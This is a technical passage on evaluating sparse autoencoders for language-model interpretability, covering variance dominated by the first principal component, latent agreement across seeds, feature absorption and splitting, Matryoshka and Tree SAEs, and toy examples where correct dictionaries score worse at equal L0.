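Take two SAEs on Qwen, each with an L0 of 64, whose FVUs outside PC1 are 0.33 and 0.22 respectively. Multiplying by 0.00112 gives total FVUs of 0.00037 and 0.00025, so variance explained is 99.963% and 99.975%. The gap shrinks from 11 percentage points to about 0.01, and both scores round to 1.000. Plotting FVU on a logarithmic axis would keep the gap visible, because the ratio of the two errors is still 1.5.

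If both SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, the one that reconstructs the other components better also has the better total score. The order can reverse if one is slightly less accurate along PC1. This happens with whitening, which rescales the activations before training so that every principal component has about the same variance. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) proposes whitening to make latents more interpretable. In Delisle and Tan's test on Qwen at k = 64, whitening cut FVU outside PC1 from 0.323 to 0.196 but raised total FVU from 0.0004 to 0.0010.

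The model's loss with the reconstruction in place can help decide between the two scores. On Qwen the loss was lower with the whitened SAE, which matches the ranking by FVU outside PC1. On GPT-2 the two FVUs disagreed in the same way, but the loss was lower with the standard SAE. FVU outside PC1 is therefore a useful addition to total FVU, but it can't replace measuring the model's loss with the reconstruction in place.

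### The same L0 and error with different latents

Two SAEs can also have the same L0, total FVU and FVU outside PC1 but different important latents. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 from five random seeds and ranked each SAE's latents by how much zeroing each one raised the model's loss. They counted a latent as shared if another seed's SAE had a dictionary direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's direction. They then repeated the training with an L1 penalty of weight β added to the TopK loss.

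| β | L0 | FVU outside PC1 | Top 50 latents shared | All latents shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.00 | 0.1394 | 6.4% | 45.8% |
| 0.03 | 63.97 | 0.1389 | 14.8% | 47.9% |
| 0.1 | 63.80 | 0.1387 | 52.1% | 51.2% |
| 0.3 | 63.47 | 0.1387 | 94.9% | 57.3% |

The first and last rows would be practically the same point on a sparsity–fidelity plot. But two runs share about 3 of their 50 most important latents without the penalty and about 47 with it.

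The runs disagree because latents can reconstruct a single direction in many ways. Suppose PC1's coefficient on a token is 600. One latent aligned exactly with PC1 can reconstruct it with a value of 600. Two partly aligned latents can do so equally well with values of 500 each. In the equation below, the first entry is the component along PC1 and the second is the component along a perpendicular direction.

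500 × (0.6, 0.8) + 500 × (0.6, −0.8) = (600, 0)

The perpendicular parts cancel whichever perpendicular direction is used, so there are infinitely many such pairs. If a second run uses a different perpendicular direction, its latents have a cosine similarity of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with those of the first run, so none of them count as shared.

TopK does not favor one solution over another as long as the latents fit within k. An L1 penalty favors the single latent because its value is 600, while the pair's values add up to 1,000.

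The example also shows why these latents rank as important. If we remove one of the pair, the reconstruction becomes (300, −400), which is missing half of PC1 and has a false signal of 400 in an unrelated direction. To see which of these errors raises the loss, Delisle and Tan removed only the perpendicular part of each top-50 latent's contribution. In four of the most affected models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the rise in loss, even though the reconstruction of PC1 was intact.

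The two-latent example doesn't fully explain what the penalty does. It suggests that a single aligned latent should replace the partly aligned ones, but on GPT-2 the number of partly aligned latents rose from 65 to 1,307, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. The penalty seems to have led different runs to the same partly aligned latents. It also needs tuning, since β = 0.3 left almost no latents active when Delisle and Tan used slightly different training settings.

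In another GPT-2 experiment, one latent pointed along PC1 from the start of training. Agreement between runs on the top 50 latents rose from 5.5% to 68%, but FVU outside PC1 worsened from 0.149 to 0.165. An equal-L0 comparison would therefore favour the SAEs whose most important latents change from run to run. The SAEs that started with the PC1 latent also had fewer working latents (2,106 instead of 2,864), which may explain part of their loss in fidelity.

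Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the latents are right, because two runs can share the same error. But if the list of important latents changes with the random seed, a researcher who trains one SAE can't treat its list as a description of the model.

### Agreement across training objectives

Delisle and Tan repeated the comparison for five kinds of SAE. The table gives the percentage of the top 50 latents that two runs share, with the models in order of PC1's share of the variance. (The JumpReLU SAEs set their thresholds on a schedule instead of learning them.)

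| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 47.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 86.0 | 98.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10.0 | 18.0 | 26.0 | 15.0 | 97.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 9.0 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 87.0 | 96.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 97.0 |
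| Gemma-2-9B | 90.0 | 90.0 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 95.0 |

ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty have the highest agreement on nearly every model, although they usually do worse on fidelity at equal L0, partly because of shrinkage. In the table, L0 ranged from 49 to 74 for the ReLU SAEs but stayed at about 64 for the TopK SAEs. This difference in L0 can't explain the result, because the ReLU SAEs still had 95% to 99% agreement in a second comparison, where their L0s were between 58 and 63.

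The Gated results vary a lot because a Gated SAE penalizes the values that switch latents on rather than those that enter the reconstruction. An added penalty on the reconstruction values raised agreement on GPT-2 from 11% to 98%. The results are also sensitive to sparsity. On Pythia-6.9B, a slightly heavier gate penalty lowered L0 from about 70 to 58 and raised agreement from 15% to 77%. A comparison of Gated SAEs at a single L0 could therefore be very misleading about how stable the important latents are.

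*Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) reports another case in which two SAEs score equally but have different latents. In an ordinary encoder, an activation's match with a latent grows with the activation's length, so a long activation can turn on a latent even when it points in the wrong direction. The paper's encoder depends mostly on direction. On Qwen3-8B, with k = 80 and about 77% of the variance explained by each SAE, the new encoder's best single latent identified labelled concepts with 81% accuracy, compared with 67% for a standard SAE. The standard SAE did better only on sentiment.

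### Removing PC1 before training

Subtracting the mean activation, a common first step, doesn't solve the problem, because massive activations occur on only a few tokens and so still vary afterward. Delisle and Tan's SAEs all had the mean subtracted. This step does remove large values that are the same on every token, which cause a different problem, dead latents. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found that subtracting the mean reduced the share of dead latents at the start of training from 83% to almost zero on a protein model.

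To fix this, they remove PC1 from what the SAE has to reconstruct. They compute PC1's direction v from the training activations, subtract the mean from each activation, and then subtract (v · x)v, the part along PC1. The SAE learns to reconstruct what is left. They add the mean and the original PC1 part to the reconstruction before putting it back into the model. The table compares the results with those of standard SAEs, also at k = 64.

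| Model | Cut in FVU outside PC1 | Cut in the rise in loss | Top 50 shared before | Top 50 shared after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.9% | 43.8% | 6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| GPT-2 | 2.2% | 8.3% | 5.5% | 73% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.6% | 10.4% | 6% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.2% | 4.7% | 87% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.8% | 2.8% | 92% | 94.5% |

(Some of the "before" figures differ from the previous table because Delisle and Tan ranked every working latent here, not just the 1,500 most active.)

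The gain in agreement is large on most models, but the gain in fidelity is large only on Qwen. The number of active latents aligned with PC1 helps explain this. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in the standard SAEs for Qwen, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B were at least slightly aligned with PC1. On ordinary tokens, the GPT-2 SAE used about 3 such latents and the Qwen SAE about 27. The averages over all tokens were about 4 for GPT-2 and 28 for Qwen. The cut-off for alignment is a cosine of only 0.1, so many of these latents probably carry other information too.

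A researcher with an existing SAE can get much of the gain in agreement without retraining by leaving partly aligned latents out of the ranking. This excluded 0.7% to 4% of working latents and raised agreement on the remaining top 50 to between 77.5% and 96%. It does not improve fidelity, because the reconstruction stays the same.

### Whether the PC1 coefficient counts towards L0

The SAE without PC1 has 64 active latents, but its reconstruction also uses the PC1 coefficient, which changes from token to token. That makes 65 numbers per token, compared with 64 for the standard SAE. To equalize the totals, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs without PC1 at k = 63. These kept 99% of the improvement in FVU outside PC1 on Qwen, 80% on Pythia-1.4B, 75% on GPT-2 and 68% on Gemma-2-2B. The conclusion still holds with equal totals, although up to a third of some already small gains came from the extra number.

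The argument against counting the PC1 coefficient is that nobody has to work out which direction is active, because it is always PC1. Description length gives a rough estimate of how much the coefficient should add to L0. In a dictionary of 14,336 latents, going from 63 to 64 active latents takes about 15 more bits, 8 to identify the extra latent and 7 for its value. The PC1 coefficient needs no bits for identification, but its values can be far larger than a latent's. If they are 60 times larger, as in the example with a value of 600, storing them at the same absolute precision takes about 6 bits more than the latent's 7, or 13 in total. Counting the coefficient as one active latent is therefore about right.

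The same question applies to any number stored outside the code. *ScopeSAE* (2026) rescales each activation by its own mean and standard deviation and stores both to undo the rescaling, so each token has two numbers in addition to its K active latents. Delisle and Tan list such extras separately, for example as 64 + 2, so readers can decide how to count them. If researchers remove PC1 for every method in a comparison, each method gets the same extra coefficient, and counting it doesn't change the ranking.

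### Where the problem is smaller

Gemma-2 models are much less affected. PC1 holds 69% to 78% of their variance, so the total score understates the remaining error by a factor of three to five, and separate runs mostly agree on the important latents even without the remedy. The effect also varies by layer. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds only 11% of the variance, and runs already agree on 96% of the top 50 latents.

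Some models need only a simpler fix, which is to leave out the first token of each text.

| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share, without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

For Gemma-2-2B, excluding all special tokens lowers PC1's share of the variance to 15%. The fix for Llama depends on the usual start-of-text marker. Without it, PC1 still holds 91% of the variance across the tokens after the first.

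Many released dictionaries avoid most of the problem by excluding certain tokens or normalizing activations. *Gemma Scope* (2024) excludes the markers at the start and end of texts, and the median ratio of FVU outside PC1 to total FVU is close to 1 for its SAEs. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs divide each activation by its length, so a massive activation no longer dominates. For the same dictionary, Delisle and Tan measured a ratio of 10.9 on the original activations and 1.03 on the normalized ones. The median for Gemma Scope 2 was 2.1, so some released dictionaries still have the problem.

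*Qwen-Scope* (2026) removes extremely long activations during training. Its SAEs have a ratio of about 1.03 at early and middle layers without these activations, and between 92 and 220 with them. About 0.8% of tokens account for the difference. Filtering hurts performance if someone later uses the SAE on all tokens. When Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 SAE this way, it was slightly better than a standard SAE on ordinary tokens, but the model's loss with the reconstruction in place rose from 4.11 to 5.32.

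Text length also matters, because massive activations often occur on the first token. In the example with a value of 600, reducing the affected tokens from 1% to 0.05%, or one in 2,000, lowers PC1's share from 97% to 64%. The ratio for a released Pythia-160M SAE also falls, from 8.1 on texts of 128 tokens to 3.0 on 512 and 1.5 on 2,049. Delisle and Tan trained their own SAEs on texts of at most 128 tokens, so their correction factors are probably too high for some models on longer texts. Researchers should remeasure w on the texts and activation scale of their own equal-L0 comparison.

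## Feature absorption and feature splitting

An SAE can also lower its L0 without losing fidelity by leaving latents inactive on tokens where they apply. The word "short" always starts with S, so a latent for "short" can represent both the word and its first letter, and the latent for "starts with S" need not fire. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this effect feature absorption. Equal-L0 comparisons favor SAEs that do this, and can also favor SAEs that split a general latent into specific ones or learn latents for combinations of unrelated features.

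### How absorption lowers L0

Suppose a parent feature is active on 20% of tokens and a child feature on 5%, always together with the parent. Both have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. A faithful dictionary has one latent for each feature. In an absorbing dictionary, the child's latent points along the sum of the two directions, and the parent's latent is inactive whenever the child is present.

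| Dictionary | Parent's latent fires on | Child's latent fires on | L0 | L1 | Recall of parent's latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 20% of tokens | 5% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% |
| Absorbing | 15% of tokens | 5% | 0.20 | 0.22 | 75% |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every token exactly. But the absorbing dictionary's parent latent doesn't fire on a quarter of the tokens that have the parent feature, so its recall is 75%. Someone who reads only examples where the latent fires won't notice the misses, because all of those examples contain the feature.

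Using one latent to represent two features together lowers L1 as well as L0. The sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1 has length √2, so a single latent with a direction of length 1 needs a value of √2, or about 1.41, to represent both features. Two separate latents would have values that add up to 2.

Absorption can also be incomplete. On tokens with both features, let the child's latent carry a fraction δ of the parent's direction, while the parent's latent has a value of 1 − δ. The reconstruction is exact for any δ. Chanin and colleagues prove that the L1 cost on these tokens is 2 − δ if the penalty ignores the lengths of the dictionary directions. If it takes them into account, the cost is

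1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

which also falls steadily, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1. L0 stays at 2 until δ reaches 1 and then drops to 1. An L1 penalty therefore rewards every step toward absorption, while an L0 penalty rewards only complete absorption.

That is enough to cause absorption without an L1 penalty. In one of the paper's toy experiments, a BatchTopK SAE with k = 2 learned to represent 12 features, including one parent and child. By the stated probabilities, an average of 2.14 features are active per sample, which is more than k allows. Absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to represent them to 1.90, and the SAE did learn an absorbing pair.

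Suppose activations contain 100 parent–child pairs like the one in the table, all in perpendicular directions. The faithful dictionary needs an L0 of 25 and the absorbing one an L0 of 20. At a matched L0 of 20, the absorbing dictionary has no error, but the faithful one has to leave out five active latents per token, which gives a squared error of 5 and an FVU of about 0.24 (ignoring the decoder bias). The faithful dictionary scores much worse even though all its directions are correct. Both dictionaries have 200 latents, so matching width wouldn't change the result.

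### Varying strengths

Absorption makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate if the two features vary in strength independently. Suppose the child's strength is always 1, but the parent's is 0.8 on half of the shared tokens and 1.2 on the other half. A latent along the sum of the two directions has to give both features the same strength. The best shared strength is 0.9 in the first case and 1.1 in the second, so each feature is off by 0.1 and the squared error is 0.02. With an L0 penalty of λ per active latent, absorption still lowers the total loss if λ is above 0.02. If the parent's strength were 0.2 or 1.8 instead, the squared error would be 0.32, so λ would have to be above 0.32.

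The parent's latent in an SAE can also fire weakly as a correction, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. When they varied the parent's strength in a toy model, the child's latent had a value of 1.27 and the parent's latent only 0.22 on a sample where both features had strength 1. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, its latent switched off. Partial absorption lowers L1 but leaves L0 unchanged wherever the parent's latent still fires, so it helps an SAE less than complete absorption does in an equal-L0 comparison.

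Absorption can also occur when the child sometimes appears without the parent. In another toy model, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, and the parent's latent still fired at only 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone.

### The first-letter study

To look for absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues needed a general feature with many known special cases, so they chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with several solved spelling examples and then a new word, and recorded the activation at that word's token. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects the letter from the activation. They could then check which latents fire on words that start with the letter.

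One SAE, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, has a latent that looks like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score is 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", and a latent for variants of that word fires instead. This second latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction of a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first latent's. However, it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction.

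Zeroing the "short" latent affected the model's spelling answer much more than zeroing any other latent. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that the model was reading the letter from the probe direction that the latent had absorbed.

They turned this test into an absorption rate with three steps:

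1. Find the letter's main latents. Start with the latent that predicts the letter best, and keep adding latents as long as each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Find the words on which all the main latents are silent but the probe still detects the letter. If a letter has more than 200 such words, sample 200.
3. Estimate how much zeroing each latent would change the model's answer. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent by at least 1.0.

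The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. If the probe classifies 1,000 words correctly, the main latents miss 120 of them, and 50 of those have a clear absorbing latent, the rate is 5%. The other 70 misses lower the main latents' recall but don't count as absorption.

The study covered hundreds of SAEs, though the paper doesn't give an exact number. Most came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The researchers also trained a few of their own, including TopK SAEs, on two other models. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider SAEs and at lower L0.

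Both trends make sense, because switching off a latent helps an SAE more at a lower L0, and a wider dictionary has more specific latents that can absorb a general one. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In a 300-latent SAE, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a 1,000-latent SAE, "Lily" and "Sue" had their own latents, and the general latent no longer fired on those names.

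Raising L0 is only a partial fix. In Gemma Scope, first-letter latents had high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. No SAE matched the probes, and the average F1 score was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also depended on the letter.

### Criticisms of the absorption metric

The original metric probably undercounts absorption, as Chanin and colleagues acknowledge. It misses cases where the main latent still fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it answers. Zeroing a latent at the original word therefore has little effect, even if that latent has absorbed the letter.

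The version in SAEBench addresses all three problems. Instead of zeroing latents, Karvonen and colleagues measure how much each one contributes along the probe's direction. If the main latents contribute M and the absorbing latents A, a word's score is

absorption score = A / (A + M)

The final score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly. If the main latents contribute 2 and an absorbing latent contributes 6, the word scores 0.75. It would score 0 under the original metric, because the main latents are still active.

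The new score has its own weakness, because in the published settings it can count any other latent with a positive contribution as absorbing, however small the contribution. Suppose the activation's projection on the probe direction is 10, the main latents contribute 6, and 20 unrelated latents contribute 0.1 each through slight overlap. The word scores 2/8 = 0.25, although no latent has clearly taken over representing the letter. A score of 0.25 could therefore reflect a few large gaps or many trivial overlaps.

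The blog post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* by kubadvorak compares the two approaches on whether a word is capitalised. The projection test flagged 12% of words, compared with 3% for random directions. The test based on the model's answers found absorption on none of the 727 words tested with Gemma 2 2B or the 273 tested with Gemma 2 9B. Gemma 2 9B did the task with 91% accuracy, so inability to do it doesn't explain why the test found no absorption.

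This is a reason to check that the model uses an absorbed direction, but it is weak evidence that the SAEBench score is too high. The confidence intervals for 12% and 3% overlap slightly, and only one property had enough words for a proper test. The projection test also required a single dominant latent, while the SAEBench score adds up many latents. The answer-based test, which gave the zero, can't detect absorption spread over several latents. Rates from the two kinds of test also aren't comparable. On first letters, kubadvorak found that the answer-based rate rose from 1.1% to 3.0% as the model's accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, while the projection-based rate stayed around 60%.

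The trend with L0 seems more robust than the absolute rates. In the same post, first-letter absorption in Gemma Scope SAEs fell from 12.7% at an L0 of 22 to 1.0% at an L0 of 445, and a test on last letters gave a curve of the same shape.

### Splitting a general latent

Feature splitting occurs when several specific latents that never fire together replace a general one. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but fails to fire on some inputs where it should.

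Suppose 10% of tokens are punctuation marks, each a comma, a full stop or a question mark. Their activations have a shared punctuation direction with strength 1, plus a direction with strength 0.5 that is specific to the type of mark. All the directions are perpendicular.

| Dictionary | Latents needed | L0 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for punctuation | 1 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
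| One latent for each mark | 3 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Both | 4 | 0.20 | 0 |

The split leaves L0 unchanged because exactly one latent fires on each punctuation mark either way. It reduces the error because each specific latent can include the direction of its own mark. An equal-L0 comparison therefore favours the second dictionary over the first if there is room for the extra latents. It also favours the second over the third, which is the only one with both a general punctuation latent and a comma latent.

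Whether feature splitting is a problem depends on what the latents are for. In one Gemma Scope SAE, "starts with L" had split into one latent for capital L and another for lower-case l. Chanin and colleagues don't consider such splits necessarily harmful, because both latents are easy to find and the finer distinction can be useful. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out that the general category may be what affects the model's behaviour. If so, a researcher who wants to study or change that behaviour has to find all the latents the category has split into.

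The first step of the absorption metric also measures splitting, since it counts the latents needed for each letter. For "L", adding the second latent raised the F1 score by about 0.08, while for "N" no extra latent added more than 0.01. Letters had more splits on average in SAEs with a lower L0.

### Latents for combinations

An SAE can use fewer active latents even when the features are unrelated. Suppose every activation represents a coloured shape, with ten possible colours and ten possible shapes. Each colour and shape has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and strength 1. A dictionary with 20 latents, one per colour and one per shape, reconstructs every activation exactly at an L0 of 2. A dictionary with 100 latents, one for each combination, does so at an L0 of 1, and reduces L1 from 2 to 1.41.

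At an L0 of 1, the 20-latent dictionary can represent the colour or the shape but not both, so its squared error is 1, and the 100-latent dictionary has the lower error. But the larger dictionary has five times as many latents to label, and none of them represents what all red shapes have in common. Identifying the active latents takes 7.6 bits in the small dictionary and 6.6 in the large one, so the large dictionary's advantage is much smaller when measured in bits than in number of active latents. With a third property that has ten values, the dictionary sizes become 30 and 1,000.

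Matching width helps only when the dictionaries are too small to hold every combination. If both have 20 latents, the one with combinations can cover just 20 of the 100 coloured shapes. If both have 100, the faithful dictionary has 80 more latents than it needs and still does worse at an L0 of 1. When features vary independently in strength, combinations are less advantageous, as is absorption.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use a three-by-three version of this example, with either six latents or nine. To look for combinations in trained SAEs, they trained a smaller SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the first SAE's dictionary directions. It broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The latent's direction is therefore close to a sum of more general directions,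 but the language model could still have a separate feature for Einstein, because a real feature could also point in roughly the same direction as such a sum.

### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE makes absorption expensive by training several dictionaries nested inside one another. The first group of latents has to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first two groups together, and so on up to the full dictionary. Let x̂_m be the reconstruction from the first m latents. The main part of the loss is

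‖x − x̂_m₁‖² + ‖x − x̂_m₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_M‖²

where m₁ is the size of the smallest dictionary and M is the full width.

Suppose that, of the parent and child in the first table, only the parent's latent is in the first group. On tokens with both features, the squared error from this group alone is 1 if the parent's latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. Both features occur on 5% of tokens, so absorption adds 0.05 to the reconstruction loss. It also lowers L0 by 0.05, so it reduces the total loss only if the sparsity penalty per active latent is greater than 1. In an ordinary SAE, absorption adds no error here, so it reduces the total loss at any positive penalty.

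General latents tend to end up in the first group because that group has few latents, and frequently firing latents reduce its error most. The design does not specify that they go there.

Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents in five nested groups, the smallest with 2,048. They compared them with BatchTopK SAEs of the same width, trained on the same data. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

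| SAE | Variance explained | FVU | Absorption | Latents per first letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 72% | 0.28 | 0.49 | 3 |
| Matryoshka | 70% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1 |

A frontier plot shows that the Matryoshka SAE has 7% more error at the same L0, but not that it has 90% less absorption. The researchers expected some loss of fidelity, because the nested losses stop the SAE from using absorption and splitting to get by with fewer active latents. At higher L0, the model's loss was similar when either design's reconstructions were substituted for the original activations, so part of the gap in squared error had little effect on the model's predictions.

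Their variations on the design support a trade-off between fidelity and reduced absorption. Giving more weight to the full dictionary's loss brought the substituted loss close to BatchTopK's but worsened absorption. Using three groups instead of five had a similar effect. Using ten reduced absorption slightly further but made fidelity much worse. Some of the lost fidelity may have a different cause, because the first groups also have to work as small SAEs, which can pull their directions away from the best ones for the full dictionary.

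This second effect harms more than fidelity. *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but mix correlated features in a single latent more often, because the first groups are so narrow. A Matryoshka SAE with reweighted nested losses did better on several tests than either a standard Matryoshka SAE or an ordinary SAE.

Other designs can also rank differently on fidelity and absorption. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gated SAEs had better fidelity than p-anneal SAEs, a ReLU design with a different sparsity penalty, but consistently more absorption. When they increased width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. A wider dictionary usually does better on a frontier plot, but the plot doesn't show this increase in absorption.

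### Less absorption without lower fidelity

A newer design suggests that the trade-off isn't fixed. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns latents to parents during training and allows a child to fire only if its parent does. On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents and L0s from 32 to 80, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs. They also reconstructed substantially better than both Matryoshka and TopK SAEs.

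A faithful dictionary still needs an extra active latent wherever a parent and child occur together, so something else in the design must more than offset that extra latent. The paper doesn't isolate the cause. Tree SAEs also have many dead latents, so their advantage doesn't come from having more working latents.

The same experiments included matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to reduce the remaining error. These had the best reconstruction of all the designs, so someone choosing an SAE by its frontier would pick them. But they also had the most absorption and splitting, significantly more than TopK.

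### Whether a dictionary has a natural level of detail

Calling splitting an error implies a right level of detail, such as "punctuation" or "comma". Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs converge on such a level as they get wider. They used eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and moved latents from wider SAEs into narrower ones.

The wider SAE's latents fell into two groups. A latent counted as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the narrower SAE. Adding novel latents to the narrower SAE raised L0 and generally lowered the error, so the narrower SAE had been missing information. The remaining latents resembled ones in the narrower SAE. Replacing those with the wider SAE's versions lowered L0 on average and lowered the error.

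The gain from the swaps is the kind we'd expect from splitting and combinations, and some of the new latents resembled several old ones at once. A wider SAE's advantage on a frontier plot therefore comes partly from describing familiar information with fewer latents and partly from finding new information. The researchers conclude that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible units, and recommend trying several widths for each task.

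Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive how the sparsity penalty affects the level of detail in a simple model. They use "absorption" for a different effect, in which one general latent replaces its children altogether. Suppose k children are active at once. Each adds the same shared direction with strength 1 and its own perpendicular direction with strength α. Separate latents reconstruct the activation exactly and cost kλ. One latent for the shared direction costs λ but leaves an error of kα². The general latent is cheaper when

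λ > α² k / (k − 1)

With α² = 0.5, the threshold is 1 for two active children and 0.625 for five. If only one child is active at a time, as with punctuation marks, a sparsity penalty alone will never stop a wide enough dictionary from splitting them, because both choices use one latent and the specific one has less error.

The formula compares only dictionaries that are entirely general or entirely specific. TopK SAEs trained on synthetic data switched from one to the other close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings, and kept a mixture of general and specific latents in the other four. On SAEs for Pythia-160M, Zhang and colleagues compared how closely dictionary directions matched general categories and their members. The pattern across word families agreed with the predicted order, including for families they had set aside in advance. Those families provide the more convincing evidence,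 because Zhang and colleagues developed this measure after family size had distorted the one they planned to use.

Neither paper rules out that the language model itself uses particular levels of detail. But the level that an SAE learns depends on its width and sparsity as well as on the model. Comparing description lengths is one way to choose a level without asking which features are real. In the MNIST experiment, the description was shorter with pen strokes than with whole digits.

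### Controls for absorption and splitting

Matching width as well as L0 limits the gains from splitting and combinations, but it doesn't prevent absorption, which needs no extra latents in the first example. So researchers also have to measure absorption or recall directly.

Absorption depends strongly on L0, so comparing a single pair of SAEs isn't enough. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead plots reconstruction and absorption across a range of sparsity levels for a new design and a standard SAE on GPT-2, each with 24,576 dictionary directions. It tests other families of concepts as well as first letters, which matters because most evidence on absorption comes from spelling.

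For a known hierarchy, the simplest measure is the general latent's recall, which is how often it fires on tokens that have the general feature. Researchers should report recall separately for each child feature, since an average of 95% could hide a child on which the latent never fires. They should also report precision, because a latent that fires on every token has perfect recall. If recall is low, they can check whether another latent carries the general direction on the missed tokens. If none does, the SAE has failed to represent the feature there rather than absorbed it.

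The hierarchy should come from labels or synthetic data rather than from which latents fire together. Cao and colleagues found that a dense latent, active on 20% of tokens, looked like the parent of many unrelated latents because it was on whenever they were. A rarer latent for words about time appeared to be the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat". Firing patterns also miss the pairs affected by absorption, which matter most here, because the parent's latent no longer fires with the child's.

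A low absorption score shows only that an SAE avoids this failure, so Chanin left the metric out of the 2026 audit of SAEBench's general quality measures. In an equal-L0 comparison, the metric is most useful when the method with slightly worse fidelity also has much less absorption, as Matryoshka does compared with BatchTopK.

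## Whether the better score at equal L0 means better latents

Absorption is one way for an SAE to gain fidelity at equal L0 while its latents get worse. To test whether the problem is more general, researchers train SAEs on synthetic activations, where they know the true features.

### A correct dictionary with the higher error

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran a simple version of this test in *Sparse but Wrong*. Their toy model has 50 features with perpendicular directions in a 100-dimensional space. The features fire at different rates, and random correlations make some pairs fire together more often than chance and others less often. On average, 11 features are active per sample, so the true L0 is 11.

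In BatchTopK SAEs trained at an L0 of 11, each latent matched exactly one feature. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures of features. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst.

They also built an SAE by hand from the true feature directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. On 100,000 samples, its squared error was 4.88. The trained SAE's was 2.73, which is 44% lower, even though none of its latents was right. The trained SAE had lower error at every L0 below 11. A training method that found exactly the true features would therefore score worse than an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on this part of a frontier plot.

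The controls from earlier sections wouldn't reveal the problem. The two SAEs have the same width and average L0. Refitting the magnitudes wouldn't help the correct SAE either, because with perpendicular directions its active latents already have the right values.

### Why mixing features lowers the error

Suppose two perpendicular features each have strength 1, and the L0 limit lets only the first feature's latent fire when both are present. With correct directions, the reconstruction misses the second feature and the squared error is 1. Adding ε times the second feature's direction to the first latent's direction, then rescaling to length 1, changes the squared error to (1 − ε)²/(1 + ε²) when both features are present and ε²/(1 + ε²) when only the first is.

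| Tilt ε | Error with both features present | Error with only the first present |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

If the two cases are equally common, a tilt of 0.5 cuts the average error from 0.5 to 0.2. A small tilt ε lowers the error by about 2ε when the features occur together and raises it by about ε² in the other case, so some tilt lowers the average error no matter how rarely the features occur together.

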